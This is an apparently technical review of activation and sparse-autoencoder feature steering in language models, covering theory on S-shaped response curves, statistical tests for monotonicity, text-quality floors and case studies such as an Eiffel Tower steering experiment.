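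with $r$ for the log-odds of the target before steering. The tanh (an S-shaped function) is less informative than it looks. Any curve between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation for some $\nu$, so a specific shape follows only if $\nu$ is close to a straight line. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) puts it accurately: the result is a tanh up to a stretching of the horizontal axis that differs between contexts. What the theorem adds is that $\nu$ always increases, and never faster than the largest slope minus the smallest. With only A, B and C in the example, the slope of $\nu$ grows from 1.12 at strength 0 to 1.73 at strength 3, so the upper half of the S is steeper than the lower half.

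If a concept contains neither the steepest nor the least steep tokens, its probability tends to zero as steering grows stronger in either direction. (According to a comment after the theorem, it returns to its unsteered value, but the formula and the proof give zero.) Taimeskhanov and colleagues contrast this with an earlier theorem by Park, Choe and Veitch, in which unrelated concepts keep a constant probability. That theorem assumes perpendicular concept directions, and real concepts probably fall somewhere between the two cases.

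### The cost of a small push

The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token of a text. Lower is better. Near zero strength, steering raises it by

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathrm{Var}_j\big(M(Z)\big)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j$ is the variance of the slopes under the model's unsteered probabilities for that context. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum of its training loss, and a minimum is flat. The variance appears because steering does harm only by changing the relative probabilities of tokens: if all slopes were equal, nothing would change.

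The benefit, in contrast, is roughly proportional to $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. In the example with A, B and C, if we take the unsteered probabilities as the truth, a strength of 0.1 raises the target total by 0.024 and the cross-entropy by 0.0015. A strength of 0.2 raises them by 0.049 and 0.0061, so doubling the strength roughly doubles the gain in the target total and quadruples the increase in cross-entropy. Weak steering should therefore increase cross-entropy only slightly relative to its effect on the target total.

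No real model is perfectly trained, and on text that differs from the training data, a small push could raise or lower the loss in proportion to $\alpha$. The theorem also implies that directions can't be ranked by how steeply the training loss changes at zero strength, because that slope would be zero for all of them. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* suggests that other averages with the same symmetry would be zero too, so it uses measures with a sign and a direction.

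### What normalisation does at large strengths

In the simplified model the cross-entropy keeps growing without limit. In a real transformer, the rescaling before every block and before the output matrix prevents this. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what follows for strong steering. The term $\alpha v$ stays in the residual stream and grows with $\alpha$, while everything that later layers add stays bounded, because they only ever read rescaled vectors. Eventually $\alpha v$ dwarfs the rest, and the final rescaling removes its length:

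$$\text{logits}(\alpha) \to W\,\mathrm{LN}(\pm v) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \pm\infty$$

Here $W$ is the output matrix and $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalisation. In the limit, the model assigns the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt, and both the cross-entropy and the probability of the target level off.

This plateau has a different cause from the one at the top of the S-curve. The S-curve flattens because the target already has nearly all the probability. Under normalisation, the curve flattens at whatever share the direction's own logits give the target, which could be 0.9 or 0.2, and the text is already unusable by then.

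Steering just before the final normalisation shows how the straight-line assumption gives way. Take a direction perpendicular to the activation, a normalisation that only rescales, and $\theta$ for the angle through which the push turns the vector. Then

$$y(\theta) = \cos\theta \; y_{\text{prompt}} + \sin\theta \; y_{\text{direction}}$$

where $y_{\text{prompt}}$ are the unsteered logits and $y_{\text{direction}}$ are the limiting ones. A push of half the activation's norm keeps 89% of the prompt's logits and mixes in 45% of the direction's. At a push equal to the norm both weights are 71%, and at three times the norm they are 32% and 95%. Straight lines are therefore a fair description up to perhaps half the norm and a poor one beyond it.

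Normalisation alone can make a curve rise and then fall, without any token like D. Suppose a target token leads its only rival by 2 in the prompt's logits and by 4 in the direction's. Its lead is $2\cos\theta + 4\sin\theta$, which peaks at 4.47 when the push is twice the norm, then falls towards 4 as the push grows. The effect is small in this example.

### Tests on real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, with 12 concepts such as joy, evil, lying and medicine. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 passages expressing each concept. The steering vector was the average activation on these passages minus the average on 500 passages that the tested model wrote from an empty prompt. In some runs, they instead subtracted the average on passages expressing the opposite concept.

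The single-token prediction matched the results well. Among the eight most likely tokens at a raw coefficient of 200, most had already peaked in probability at a smaller coefficient, and a few rose throughout. For "evil", the tokens that strong steering favoured included "horrifying", "destruction" and "murderous". The simplified model fits steering at an intermediate layer less well, because the tokens that dominated there generally did not have extreme values of $M(z)$, although they did at the last layer. The later layers evidently change the slopes.

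To measure concept probability, the team sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. With 384 yes-or-no labels per point, sampling error alone can reach about 2.6 percentage points, so a dip of that size would not be evidence of a real decrease. They describe the curves as mostly sigmoidal in the main text and call the prediction "more often true than false" in the appendix. They compare the shapes by eye and do not report how well a fitted S-curve matches the points.

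The departures are at least as instructive as the agreements:

- For some layers and concepts, a punctuation mark such as a hyphen or full stop became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the output degenerated. In the terms of the example, this is D.
- Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
- Lying gave less clean curves than joy.
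- When Gemma 3 1B was steered toward "evil", the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge model wrongly accepted as evil. A stricter judge prompt with examples of what not to count removed most of the early bump.

The last case suggests that a non-monotonic response may come from the judge model. But the team introduced the stricter prompt after seeing the dip, and revising a judge prompt until the curve matches a theory's prediction provides only weak support for that theory.

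The original judge prompt was also very permissive, since any word linked to the concept was enough for a yes, even in a sentence that made no sense. An S-curve under this criterion shows that concept words become more frequent, and it may reach its top only after the text is unusable. As predicted, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths in all the models.

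### Earlier and independent evidence for the S-shape

Researchers first chose the tanh curve based on observations. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered four 7-billion-parameter models toward concepts such as truthfulness, humour and compliance. They took their directions from linear classifiers and difference-of-means vectors, and tried 31 strengths on 64 prompts. At moderate strengths, the probability of the concept changed in proportion to $\alpha$. Because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, they assumed a tanh curve, and used it to fit a single number for how well a concept could be steered. They also assumed from their plots that log-perplexity (cross-entropy) grows with $\alpha^2$. The later theorem supports this quadratic only near $\alpha = 0$.

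Two features of their method limit what we can infer from these curves about ordinary additive steering. They steered 8 to 32 layers at once, and after each addition they rescaled the activation to its original length. With this rescaling, a very large $\alpha$ replaces the activation's direction with the steering direction, so the effect also has to level off for geometric reasons.

Their results also show that a model may cover only a small part of the S-shaped curve in practice. With perplexity kept below 10, steering moved compliance in the base Mistral model from 0.00 to 0.98, but creativity in Llama 2 Chat only from 0.24 to 0.53. Steering can also smoothly change the wrong behaviour. The "appropriateness" direction was meant to make models refuse toxic requests and answer harmless ones, but it raised or lowered their compliance with both.

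Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reached the logistic curve from a different starting point. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, and steering as a shift in its prior log-odds. Examples in the prompt add evidence on the same scale:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\kappa}$$

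where $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt and the other letters are fitted constants. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about whether a statement is something the model would say, for personas such as narcissism. Predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, averaged over five personas.

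A yes-or-no question is the most favourable case for a logistic curve. With one target token and one likely alternative, each group has only one token that matters, so its average slope can't shift and the gap between the two averages stays constant. Even so, the straight line held only for $m$ between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. In one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The equation also implies that adding a few examples to the prompt can move the whole curve sideways, so a strength that has almost no effect on the model with one prompt can change its answer with another.

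Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, followed the log-odds further out. They compared the probabilities of two matched answers, one expressing the concept and one its opposite, in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The log-odds first changed in a straight line, then bent, then flattened. Their model multiplies the straight line by a factor that decays with distance:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (a\,m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

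The idea is that a strong push moves the activation out of the region where the later layers can process it properly. When $p$ is above one half, the decay dominates and the log-odds return toward $b$, so this equation allows a curve that turns back. Most fits explained more than 95% of the variance. But the constants in $D$ differ between positive and negative $m$, so each curve has nine adjustable parameters, which make a smooth curve easy to fit. The fits are therefore better evidence for the shape than for its cause, and normalisation would also produce the flattening.

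### What carries over to SAE features

None of these experiments steered with an SAE feature. Bigelow and colleagues and Taimeskhanov and colleagues both name SAEs as future work. However, the theorems divide fairly cleanly by what their proofs use.

The large-strength limit applies to any SAE decoder direction, because it needs only a non-zero direction (for one common type of normalisation, one that is still non-zero after subtracting its mean). It also applies to clamping, since a large enough clamped value outweighs the feature's original activation. The single peak in each token's probability follows from the logits being linear in steering strength, and the quadratic increase in loss also assumes perfect training. Neither result depends on where the vector came from, so within the simplified model both hold for a decoder direction too.

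The guarantee that the target's probability never falls as steering gets stronger does not carry over to SAE features. It depends on the separation of slopes, which comes from subtracting contrasting contexts from target contexts. SAE training involves no such subtraction, so the tokens with the steepest slopes may not belong to the behaviour named in a feature's label. Arad and colleagues' layer-8 feature for "primary", which produced "school" under strong steering, looks like an example. A developer can look for competing tokens in advance by listing those that the logit lens ranks highest, though the list becomes less reliable the more layers follow the steered one.

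The rate formula itself is more general than the straight lines. Let $g(y)$ be the rate at which the log-probability of a whole response $y$ changes with strength. Because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one, the probability $P$ of getting a response with the target behaviour obeys

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\big(\bar g_{\text{in}} - \bar g_{\text{out}}\big)$$

This holds for any model and any direction, as long as the probabilities vary smoothly with strength. But each response's $g$ now changes with $\alpha$, because the later layers react to the steering and the steered tokens become input for the tokens that follow. The gap can therefore change sign more than once, and the SAE's weights alone don't determine it.

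Some measured response curves for SAE features reverse direction. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two Qwen3 models refused more unsafe requests as steering strength increased to about 0.3 to 0.5, and then refusals collapsed to near zero. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sort single-feature sweeps into monotonic responses, mode switches (where the curve reverses while the text is still coherent) and breakdown. The theory does not rule out any of the three for a decoder direction.

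## How can one test whether the response is monotonic?

The claim that more steering gives more of the behaviour can refer to the average over many prompts, to each prompt separately, or to the probability of each target token. The token claim is the strongest. If every target token keeps gaining probability on a prompt, their total probability rises too. If the score never falls on any prompt, the average never falls either. The reverse doesn't hold, since the average can rise while the score falls on some prompts.

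In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, the probability of most single tokens rises and then falls as steering strength increases, while the total probability of the concept's tokens keeps rising, so there is little reason to test tokens one by one. Whether to test the average across prompts or the curve for each prompt depends on the use. A company that wants shorter answers across a million conversations can work with the average, but a user who raises the strength in one conversation needs the curve for that prompt to rise.

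### What an average can hide

If steering raises a score by 3 on two-thirds of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average rises by about 1.7. The average curve doesn't show that a third of the prompts moved the wrong way.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured response curves for single prompts in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat with difference-of-means vectors, not SAE features, on 40 datasets of two-option questions. Each dataset covered one trait, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other option from the logit of the option that expresses the trait. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. A negative slope means that steering toward the trait made the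 model less likely to choose the option that expresses it. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes.

Sampling noise can't explain these reversals, because the model computes logits directly, without sampling. The question format explains some of them. In some datasets, the slope depended heavily on whether the trait option was labelled A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even though the training questions balanced these labels. The share of negative slopes understates how many curves are non-monotonic, since a curve can have a positive slope overall and still fall at the highest strength.

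Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found that vectors built from seven kinds of training prompt all had a positive average effect but often moved individual answers the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on 36 of these datasets, Braun (2026) found that about a third of answers moved the wrong way overall, with a range of 3% to 50% for single datasets. Even in the six datasets that steered best, the share was 9.5% to 22.5%, depending on the training prompts. Two vectors for the same trait could also differ in which questions they moved the wrong way. Braun compared strength 1 with no steering, so these figures cover only one step of each curve.

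The evidence for SAE features is less direct. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added one unit of a feature's decoder direction at the last token of a passage and recorded the change in every logit. Duan took the absolute cosine between each passage's change and the average change. An average cosine of 1 would mean that the feature always moves the logits along the same line. The average was 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M, 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2, and only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that, in the two larger models, a feature's average effect is a poor description of its effect on a given passage. It doesn't show that any target behaviour reversed, because the cosine covers the whole vocabulary and ignores the sign.

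### Designing the sweep

The steering strengths should lie on both sides of zero, since pushing along $-d$ doesn't always have the opposite effect to pushing along $d$. They should be closest together where the score changes fastest. Khan and colleagues put most of their strengths at the low end for this reason. That helps to find where a response begins, but their last steps, from 5 to 10 to 20, are too coarse to locate where the score reverses at high strengths.

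A test also needs a rule for features that have no effect, because a flat response never falls and so counts as monotonic. Khan and colleagues gave a tied top rank in the correlations to features that never reached their threshold, and left those features out of the regression. For a monotonicity test, it is simpler to require a minimum total rise and report the flat features separately.

A test should use the same prompts at every strength, because the effect of steering can depend on the prompt. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), which steers with vectors from a regression, reports that the share of extraverted statements the model chose changed monotonically over the whole range of strengths, but that steering had no observable effect when the prompt described an extraverted character. If a researcher used one kind of prompt at low strengths and another at high strengths,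 the change of prompts could look like a turn in the curve.

The number of responses determines how small a drop the sweep can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs nearly 400 independent responses at each strength. About 150 are enough to detect a fall from 98.6% to 91.7%, because rates near 100% vary less. Testing each prompt's curve separately takes far more responses, since with 12 responses to one prompt, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

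Responses to the same prompt also tend to resemble each other. If there are $m$ responses per prompt and the correlation between them is $r$, then $n$ responses carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. For 6 prompts with 12 responses each, a correlation of 0.1 reduces 72 responses to the equivalent of 34. A cluster bootstrap allows for this by drawing whole prompts at random with replacement, recomputing the score, and repeating the process many times. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this for a rate of 87.5%, the 95% interval widened from 79.4–92.7% to 77.1–96.9%.

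Text quality needs a check at every strength. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports the share of valid responses at every strength it tests. This share stays above 88% for every type of question up to strength 2 but is below 68% at strength 4, so the paper bases its conclusions on strengths up to 2. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers a model toward seven ways of asking questions. It connects the points on each curve only where a fluency and format score is above 4.0, and plots the rest as separate markers. This is helpful because it shows which part of a rising curve consists of usable text.

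Finally, the test requires random directions that disturb the residual stream by the same amount, and unrelated SAE features at the same strength, as controls. If steering with these controls also changes the behaviour score, part of the curve comes from the disturbance rather than the chosen feature.

### Three features on one grid

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, has most of these elements. The table shows its results for three features of Qwen3-1.7B. For #22082 (labelled as humans creating art) and #2932 (metaphysical questions), the score is the share of responses that contain at least one of eight philosophical nouns, such as "consciousness" or "meaning". The model gave 72 responses at each strength, to three introspective prompts and three practical ones, such as a request for a tomato soup recipe. For F-disc (labelled "AI self-disclaimer"),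 the score is the share of responses with a phrase such as "as an AI", out of 96 responses to eight questions about the model's identity.

| Feature and measure | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #22082, philosophical nouns | 0.0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| #22082, degenerate text | 6.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| #2932, philosophical nouns | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |
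| #2932, degenerate text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 88.9% |
| F-disc, disclaimers | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| F-disc, degenerate text | 10.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen classify #22082 as monotonic, #2932 as breakdown and F-disc as a mode switch. The breakdown label clearly fits #2932, whose score collapses at +1000 because 88.9% of the responses there are loops or strings of unrelated tokens.

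The smooth rise of #22082 comes partly from averaging. In a larger unsteered sample, philosophical nouns appeared in 82% of responses to introspective prompts and 0.3% of responses to practical ones. The 50% at strength 0 is therefore almost certainly an average of introspective prompts near their ceiling and practical prompts near zero. Most of the rise at negative strengths must come from the introspective prompts, and most of the rise at positive strengths from philosophical nouns appearing in responses about recipes and car repairs.

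### Rank correlation and trend tests

Spearman's rank correlation replaces strengths and scores with their ranks and measures how well the two orders agree. With $n$ strengths, no ties, and $\delta_i$ for the difference between the two ranks at strength $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 for a curve that rises at every step. The scores of #22082 have ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, which gives $\rho = 0.9$. The Mann–Kendall test compares the scores within each pair of strengths. For #22082, the higher strength has the higher score in nine of the ten pairs. If strength had no effect, all 120 orderings of the five scores would be equally likely. Only five of them have at most one pair in which the score falls as strength rises, so $p = 5/120 \approx 0.04$.

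Both tests look for a trend, but a curve can have a strong trend and still reverse direction. Suppose a score climbs in steps of 10 from 10 to 90 over nine strengths, then drops to 55 at the tenth. The rank correlation is still 0.88, despite the 35-point drop, because ranking discards the size of the drop and the many rising steps outweigh the single falling one.

The correlation also depends on which strengths are tested. The score for feature #2932 rises at three steps and collapses at the fourth, which gives a correlation of exactly 0. If the sweep had included five more strengths below +500 and the score had kept rising across them, the same feature would have a correlation of 0.45.

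A correlation near zero is not evidence that strength has no effect. F-disc has a correlation of only −0.3, though steering moves its score between 0 and 87.5%. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) concludes from a correlation near zero and an isotonic fit that two of its metrics are independent, but a curve that rises and then falls can produce the same results.

### Isotonic regression and the last drop

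Isotonic regression finds the non-falling curve closest to the data. With $y_i$ for the observed scores and $w_i$ for the number of responses behind each, it chooses fitted values $g_i$ that solve

$$\min_{g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots \le g_n} \; \sum_i w_i\,(y_i - g_i)^2$$

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does this by moving through the scores from left to right. When a score is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their weighted average. If that average is lower than the value to its left, the algorithm merges that value too, and so on until no value is lower than the one before it. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) notes that the same averages minimise a family of other loss functions. For counts of yes-or-no outcomes, the result is therefore also the maximum-likelihood curve.

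For #22082, only the last step falls, from 71 of 72 responses to 66 of 72. Pooling the two gives 137 of 144, so the fitted curve is 0, 9.7, 50.0, 95.1 and 95.1%. (A fitted curve of this kind can also help in choosing a strength.)

One can test whether the fall exceeds sampling noise with Fisher's exact test. The probability that chance alone would split the seven misses at least this unevenly between two equal groups is $p = 0.12$. The usual normal approximation gives 0.05. Both calculations treat the responses as independent and ignore that we are testing this step because the score fell there. Correcting for either would weaken the evidence, so noise is a reasonable explanation of the fall. The four degenerate responses at +1000 may also account for much of it. If all four were among the six misses, the rate among the other responses would be 66 of 68, or 97.1%.

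But showing that a drop could be noise doesn't show that the true curve never falls. A 95% interval for the change, built from the Wilson intervals of the two rates, runs from a rise of 0.6 percentage points to a fall of 15.7. A researcher who wants to claim monotonicity should state the largest acceptable fall in advance, say 5 points, and show that the interval excludes anything larger. With 72 responses per strength, the interval here is too wide to exclude falls of more than 5 points.

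For F-disc, the disclaimer rate drops by 53 points between 0 and +500, which is nine times the standard error. Even if the 12 responses to each question were exact copies of one another, the drop would still be 2.6 times the resulting standard error.

The share of variance explained by an isotonic fit can summarise how close a whole curve is to monotonic. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026), which compares test questions, proves that no other non-falling function explains a larger share. For the five points of #22082, the share is 99.7%. For F-disc, the best rising curve explains 26% and the best falling curve 36%, so neither describes the response adequately. To test for monotonicity, one can simulate many sweeps from the fitted curve and count how often their scores deviate from a monotonic fit by at least as much as the real scores do.

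### Mode switches

At +500, a contemplative voice replaces F-disc's disclaimers, and words typical of introspection rise from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. The disclaimer rate also rose and then fell on eight other introspective prompts, measuring 0, 8, 23, 2 and 0% across the same strengths.

However, most of this text is damaged. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call a response intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and at least 60% of its words are distinct. By this standard, 89 of 96 responses were intact without steering, compared with 12 of 96 at +500. Many responses began fluently but then repeated the same phrases about pondering the nature of thought.

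Their cleaner example is feature #3997 in Gemma-2-2B, whose label also mentions AI disclaimers. They steered it on three introspective prompts, collected 36 responses at each strength, and also counted responses written mainly in the first person plural ("we").

| Strength | −400 | −200 | −100 | 0 | +100 | +200 | +400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 2.8% | 61.1% | 77.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 55.6% |
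| "We" voice | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Degenerate text | 13.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.9% |

At −200, every response uses the "we" voice, and 88.9% are intact. This is good evidence that the label describes only part of what the feature does, but weaker evidence that the response is non-monotonic, which is how Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen define a mode switch. As strength increases from −200 to +200, the disclaimer rate never falls and the "we" voice never rises. The disclaimer rate falls only at +400, where the text has become repetitive. The "we" voice also doesn't fully replace the disclaimer at −200, since 61.1% of responses there contain both.

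Neither example, then, clearly shows a score reversing in coherent text. F-disc's score does reverse, but mostly in damaged text, and the Gemma feature's scores move steadily as long as the text is coherent. The problem with using the Gemma feature to adjust disclaimers is that reducing them also changes who seems to be speaking, which a response curve for disclaimers alone would not show.

### When the coherence check fails

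In the degeneration figures, a response counts as degenerate if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains at least 21 identical characters in a row. Text that recycles whole phrases meets none of these criteria. With F-disc at +500, 0% of responses count as degenerate, but lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total) is 0.46 of the unsteered value. At +1000, diversity is 0.16 of the unsteered value, and only 2.1% of responses count as degenerate. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with three features at once, diversity fell to 0.35 on practical prompts, again with 0% degeneration.

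A diversity measure can't replace the rules, because it also misses some degenerate responses. In another three-feature test, diversity was 95% of normal even though 30.6% of responses were degenerate. The ratio also tends to fall as texts get longer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen didn't calibrate their threshold for intact text against human judgement.

The same weakness affected their search for further mode switches. Before generating the data, they fixed a rule for 50 high-ranking Qwen features, each with its own set of marker nouns taken from texts that strongly activate it. A feature counts as a mode switch if, at some strength,

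- its marker rate is at least 30 points below the highest rate in the sweep,
- fewer than 10% of responses are degenerate, and
- the text is less than twice as surprising to the unsteered model as normal text, measured by cross-entropy.

Across 12,000 responses, the rule classified 38 features as monotonic or flat, 11 as breakdown and one as a mode switch. The mode switch was a false alarm. Its text alternated between words and commas (", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings"). No repetition rule detected this because no word directly follows itself.

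The rule also missed F-disc, for two reasons. The marker nouns for F-disc come from introspective text, so their rate rose to 97.9% at +500, when the rule required a fall. The contemplative text was also 6.8 times as surprising as normal text, far over the limit. The surprise condition favors repetitive text over a real change of voice, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and a change of voice is unexpected by definition. As written, the marker condition also doesn't require a reversal, since any steadily rising curve is far below its peak at the low end. A more direct rule would require three strengths that produce coherent text, with the score at the middle strength higher than at both others, or lower than at both, by more than sampling noise.

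Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then ran an unplanned search. They ranked the non-degenerate results by how much the mix of nouns had changed and gave the ten most changed to language-model reviewers. The reviewers classified the text as degenerate in all twenty reviews, two per case. One of the ten cases came from #22082, the example of a monotonic response, so a good deal of its high-scoring text may also be recycled. Passing the three repetition rules is only weak evidence against that. These results can't show how common mode switches are, because Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths where its style changed.

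### Comparing with random directions

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen at strength −1000 with the top-ranked feature, labelled "philosophy of mind", and with 50 random directions. Both distorted the residual stream by almost the same amount and reduced lexical diversity to 65% of normal. The random directions produced more degenerate text (8.5% against 4.4%). Steering this strongly therefore does considerable damage in any direction, which could partly explain a fall in a behaviour score at −1000.

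The kind of damage did depend on direction. In a smaller run with five random directions, 31 of 40 soup recipes still had an intact structure and included tomato or olive oil. Suppressing three related features together, with about the same distortion, filled 7 of 72 responses with invented codes and product names instead of content. A detector for this pattern flagged 6 of 2,400 responses under random directions, and most of those were false alarms such as "fiscal year (FY)". Five sets of three unrelated features produced no responses with this pattern out of 360, although they often damaged the text in other ways.

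These controls measure damage to the text. To separate the feature's own effect on the behaviour from the effect of disturbing the model, a researcher would also score the randomly steered responses for the target behaviour at every strength and plot that curve beside the feature's.

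## How far can the behaviour be moved before the text breaks down?

A response curve that rises at every step is of little use if most of the rise comes at strengths where the model no longer writes proper sentences. The curve is useful only where the text is still acceptable, so how far the behaviour can be moved depends on how large a drop in text quality one will accept.

Let $Q(\alpha)$ be the quality of the text at strength $\alpha$, measured on the same responses as the behaviour score $S(\alpha)$, and let $q$ be the coherence floor. The reachable range is

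$$R(q) = \{\,S(\alpha) : Q(\alpha) \ge q\,\}$$

Lowering the floor $q$ keeps every strength that was already allowed and may add more, so $R(q)$ either grows or stays the same. A feature's range therefore depends on the floor, and a claim such as "this feature takes refusals from 20% to 90%" is incomplete unless it states the floor.

If the behaviour score is still rising when text quality falls to the lowest acceptable level, that quality limit sets the maximum score, and a user who accepts worse text can reach a higher one. If the score peaks while the text is still acceptable, as it would in a mode switch, accepting slightly worse text doesn't raise the maximum.

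The results for seven question types in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* show how much the floor can matter. Steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote one question about each of 200 debate topics, and a judge model sorted the questions into the seven types. The score is the share of questions of the wanted type. The steering vectors combine several SAE features, so these are not single-feature results. The last column includes only strengths at which the questions averaged at least 4.5 out of 5 for fluency and format.

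| Wanted type of question | Highest score on the curve | Highest score with quality of at least 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | about 0.7 | 0.44 |
| Scope | about 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Consequences | above 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Evidence | above 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Alternatives | above 0.9 | 0.90 |

The other two types, criteria and implementation, reached about 0.7 and above 0.9. Quality began to fall at smaller strengths for questions about causes and evidence, possibly because the unsteered model rarely asks them and needs stronger steering to do so. But a question type with a low ceiling in one setup can have a higher one in another. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, under a stricter floor of 4.9, questions about causes reached 1.00 and questions about scope 0.93.

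Average fluency can meet a floor even when many responses fall below it. On a scale from 0 to 2, a steering strength at which half the responses are perfect and half are gibberish averages 1, which meets a floor of 1. A minimum share of acceptable responses is a safer floor, though few of the experiments below report one.

### Turning a behaviour down

Clamping and adding differ sharply at the lower end of the range. Clamping a feature to zero has no effect on tokens where the feature was inactive, whereas subtracting its direction $d$ affects every token. Suppose the feature's activations on five successive tokens are 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0. Clamping to zero subtracts $4d$ from the residual stream on the third token and doesn't change the other four, while steering by $-6d$ shifts all five by the same amount.

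Clamping a feature to zero is a mild intervention because most features are inactive on most tokens. Once the feature contributes nothing, the clamp can't lower the score any further, and any remaining behaviour comes from other features or from activity that the SAE fails to capture.

Subtraction has no such limit. It keeps pushing along $-d$ and can remove a behaviour completely, as it did with the philosophical nouns in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's sweep of feature #22082. Clamping to a negative value can also go further than clamping to zero, because it pushes even on tokens where the feature is inactive.

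Some behaviours can only be increased from their unsteered level. An unsteered model doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower when it suggests business ideas, so steering with an Eiffel Tower feature can't reduce the mentions any further.

### The Eiffel Tower study

The Eiffel Tower version of Golden Gate Claude shows one feature's range in detail. The experimenters steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with feature #21576 at layer 15 of 32, the only feature they found at that layer that was clearly about the tower. They added its direction at a range of strengths and collected responses of up to 256 tokens to 50 prompts. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, graded each response from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The experimenters also measured how often three-word sequences repeated and how unlikely the text was under the unsteered model.

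At low strengths, the concept grade stayed at zero and the grades for fluency and instruction following stayed near 2. When the strength reached about half the typical norm of the layer's activations, the model began to mention the tower, but fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. The concept grade fell again only at higher strengths, because the text had by then broken down into strings such as "E E E E E".

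Norms in this model grow roughly in line with the layer number, so half the norm at layer 15 is about 7.5. The experimenters also describe the best strength as about twice the feature's maximum activation of 4.77, or about 9.5. In manual trials, the usable range was narrow. When asked "Who are you?", the model answered as a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

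The experimenters tested the best steering strength on 400 prompts, with responses of up to 512 tokens. For comparison, they gave the unsteered model a system prompt telling it to refer to the tower in every answer. The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. The prompted model's fluency was 1.55. The combined score, a harmonic mean of the three grades, was 0.44 with steering and 1.67 with the prompt.

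That 0.44 is much lower than the three averages suggest, since the harmonic mean of 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78 is 1.00. The difference arises because the combined score comes from each response separately, and a single zero grade makes it zero. With grades of 0, 1 and 2, the lowest possible value without a zero is 1. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56% of the responses had a zero for something. (The experimenters mention a failure rate of about 20% elsewhere, presumably for a later version of the setup.)

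In the later version, clamping the feature at the same value instead of adding raised the concept grade without lowering the other two grades. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 and penalising repeated tokens reduced repetition and improved fluency without weakening the concept. Neither sampling change alters the feature, so the reachable range also depends on the sampling settings.

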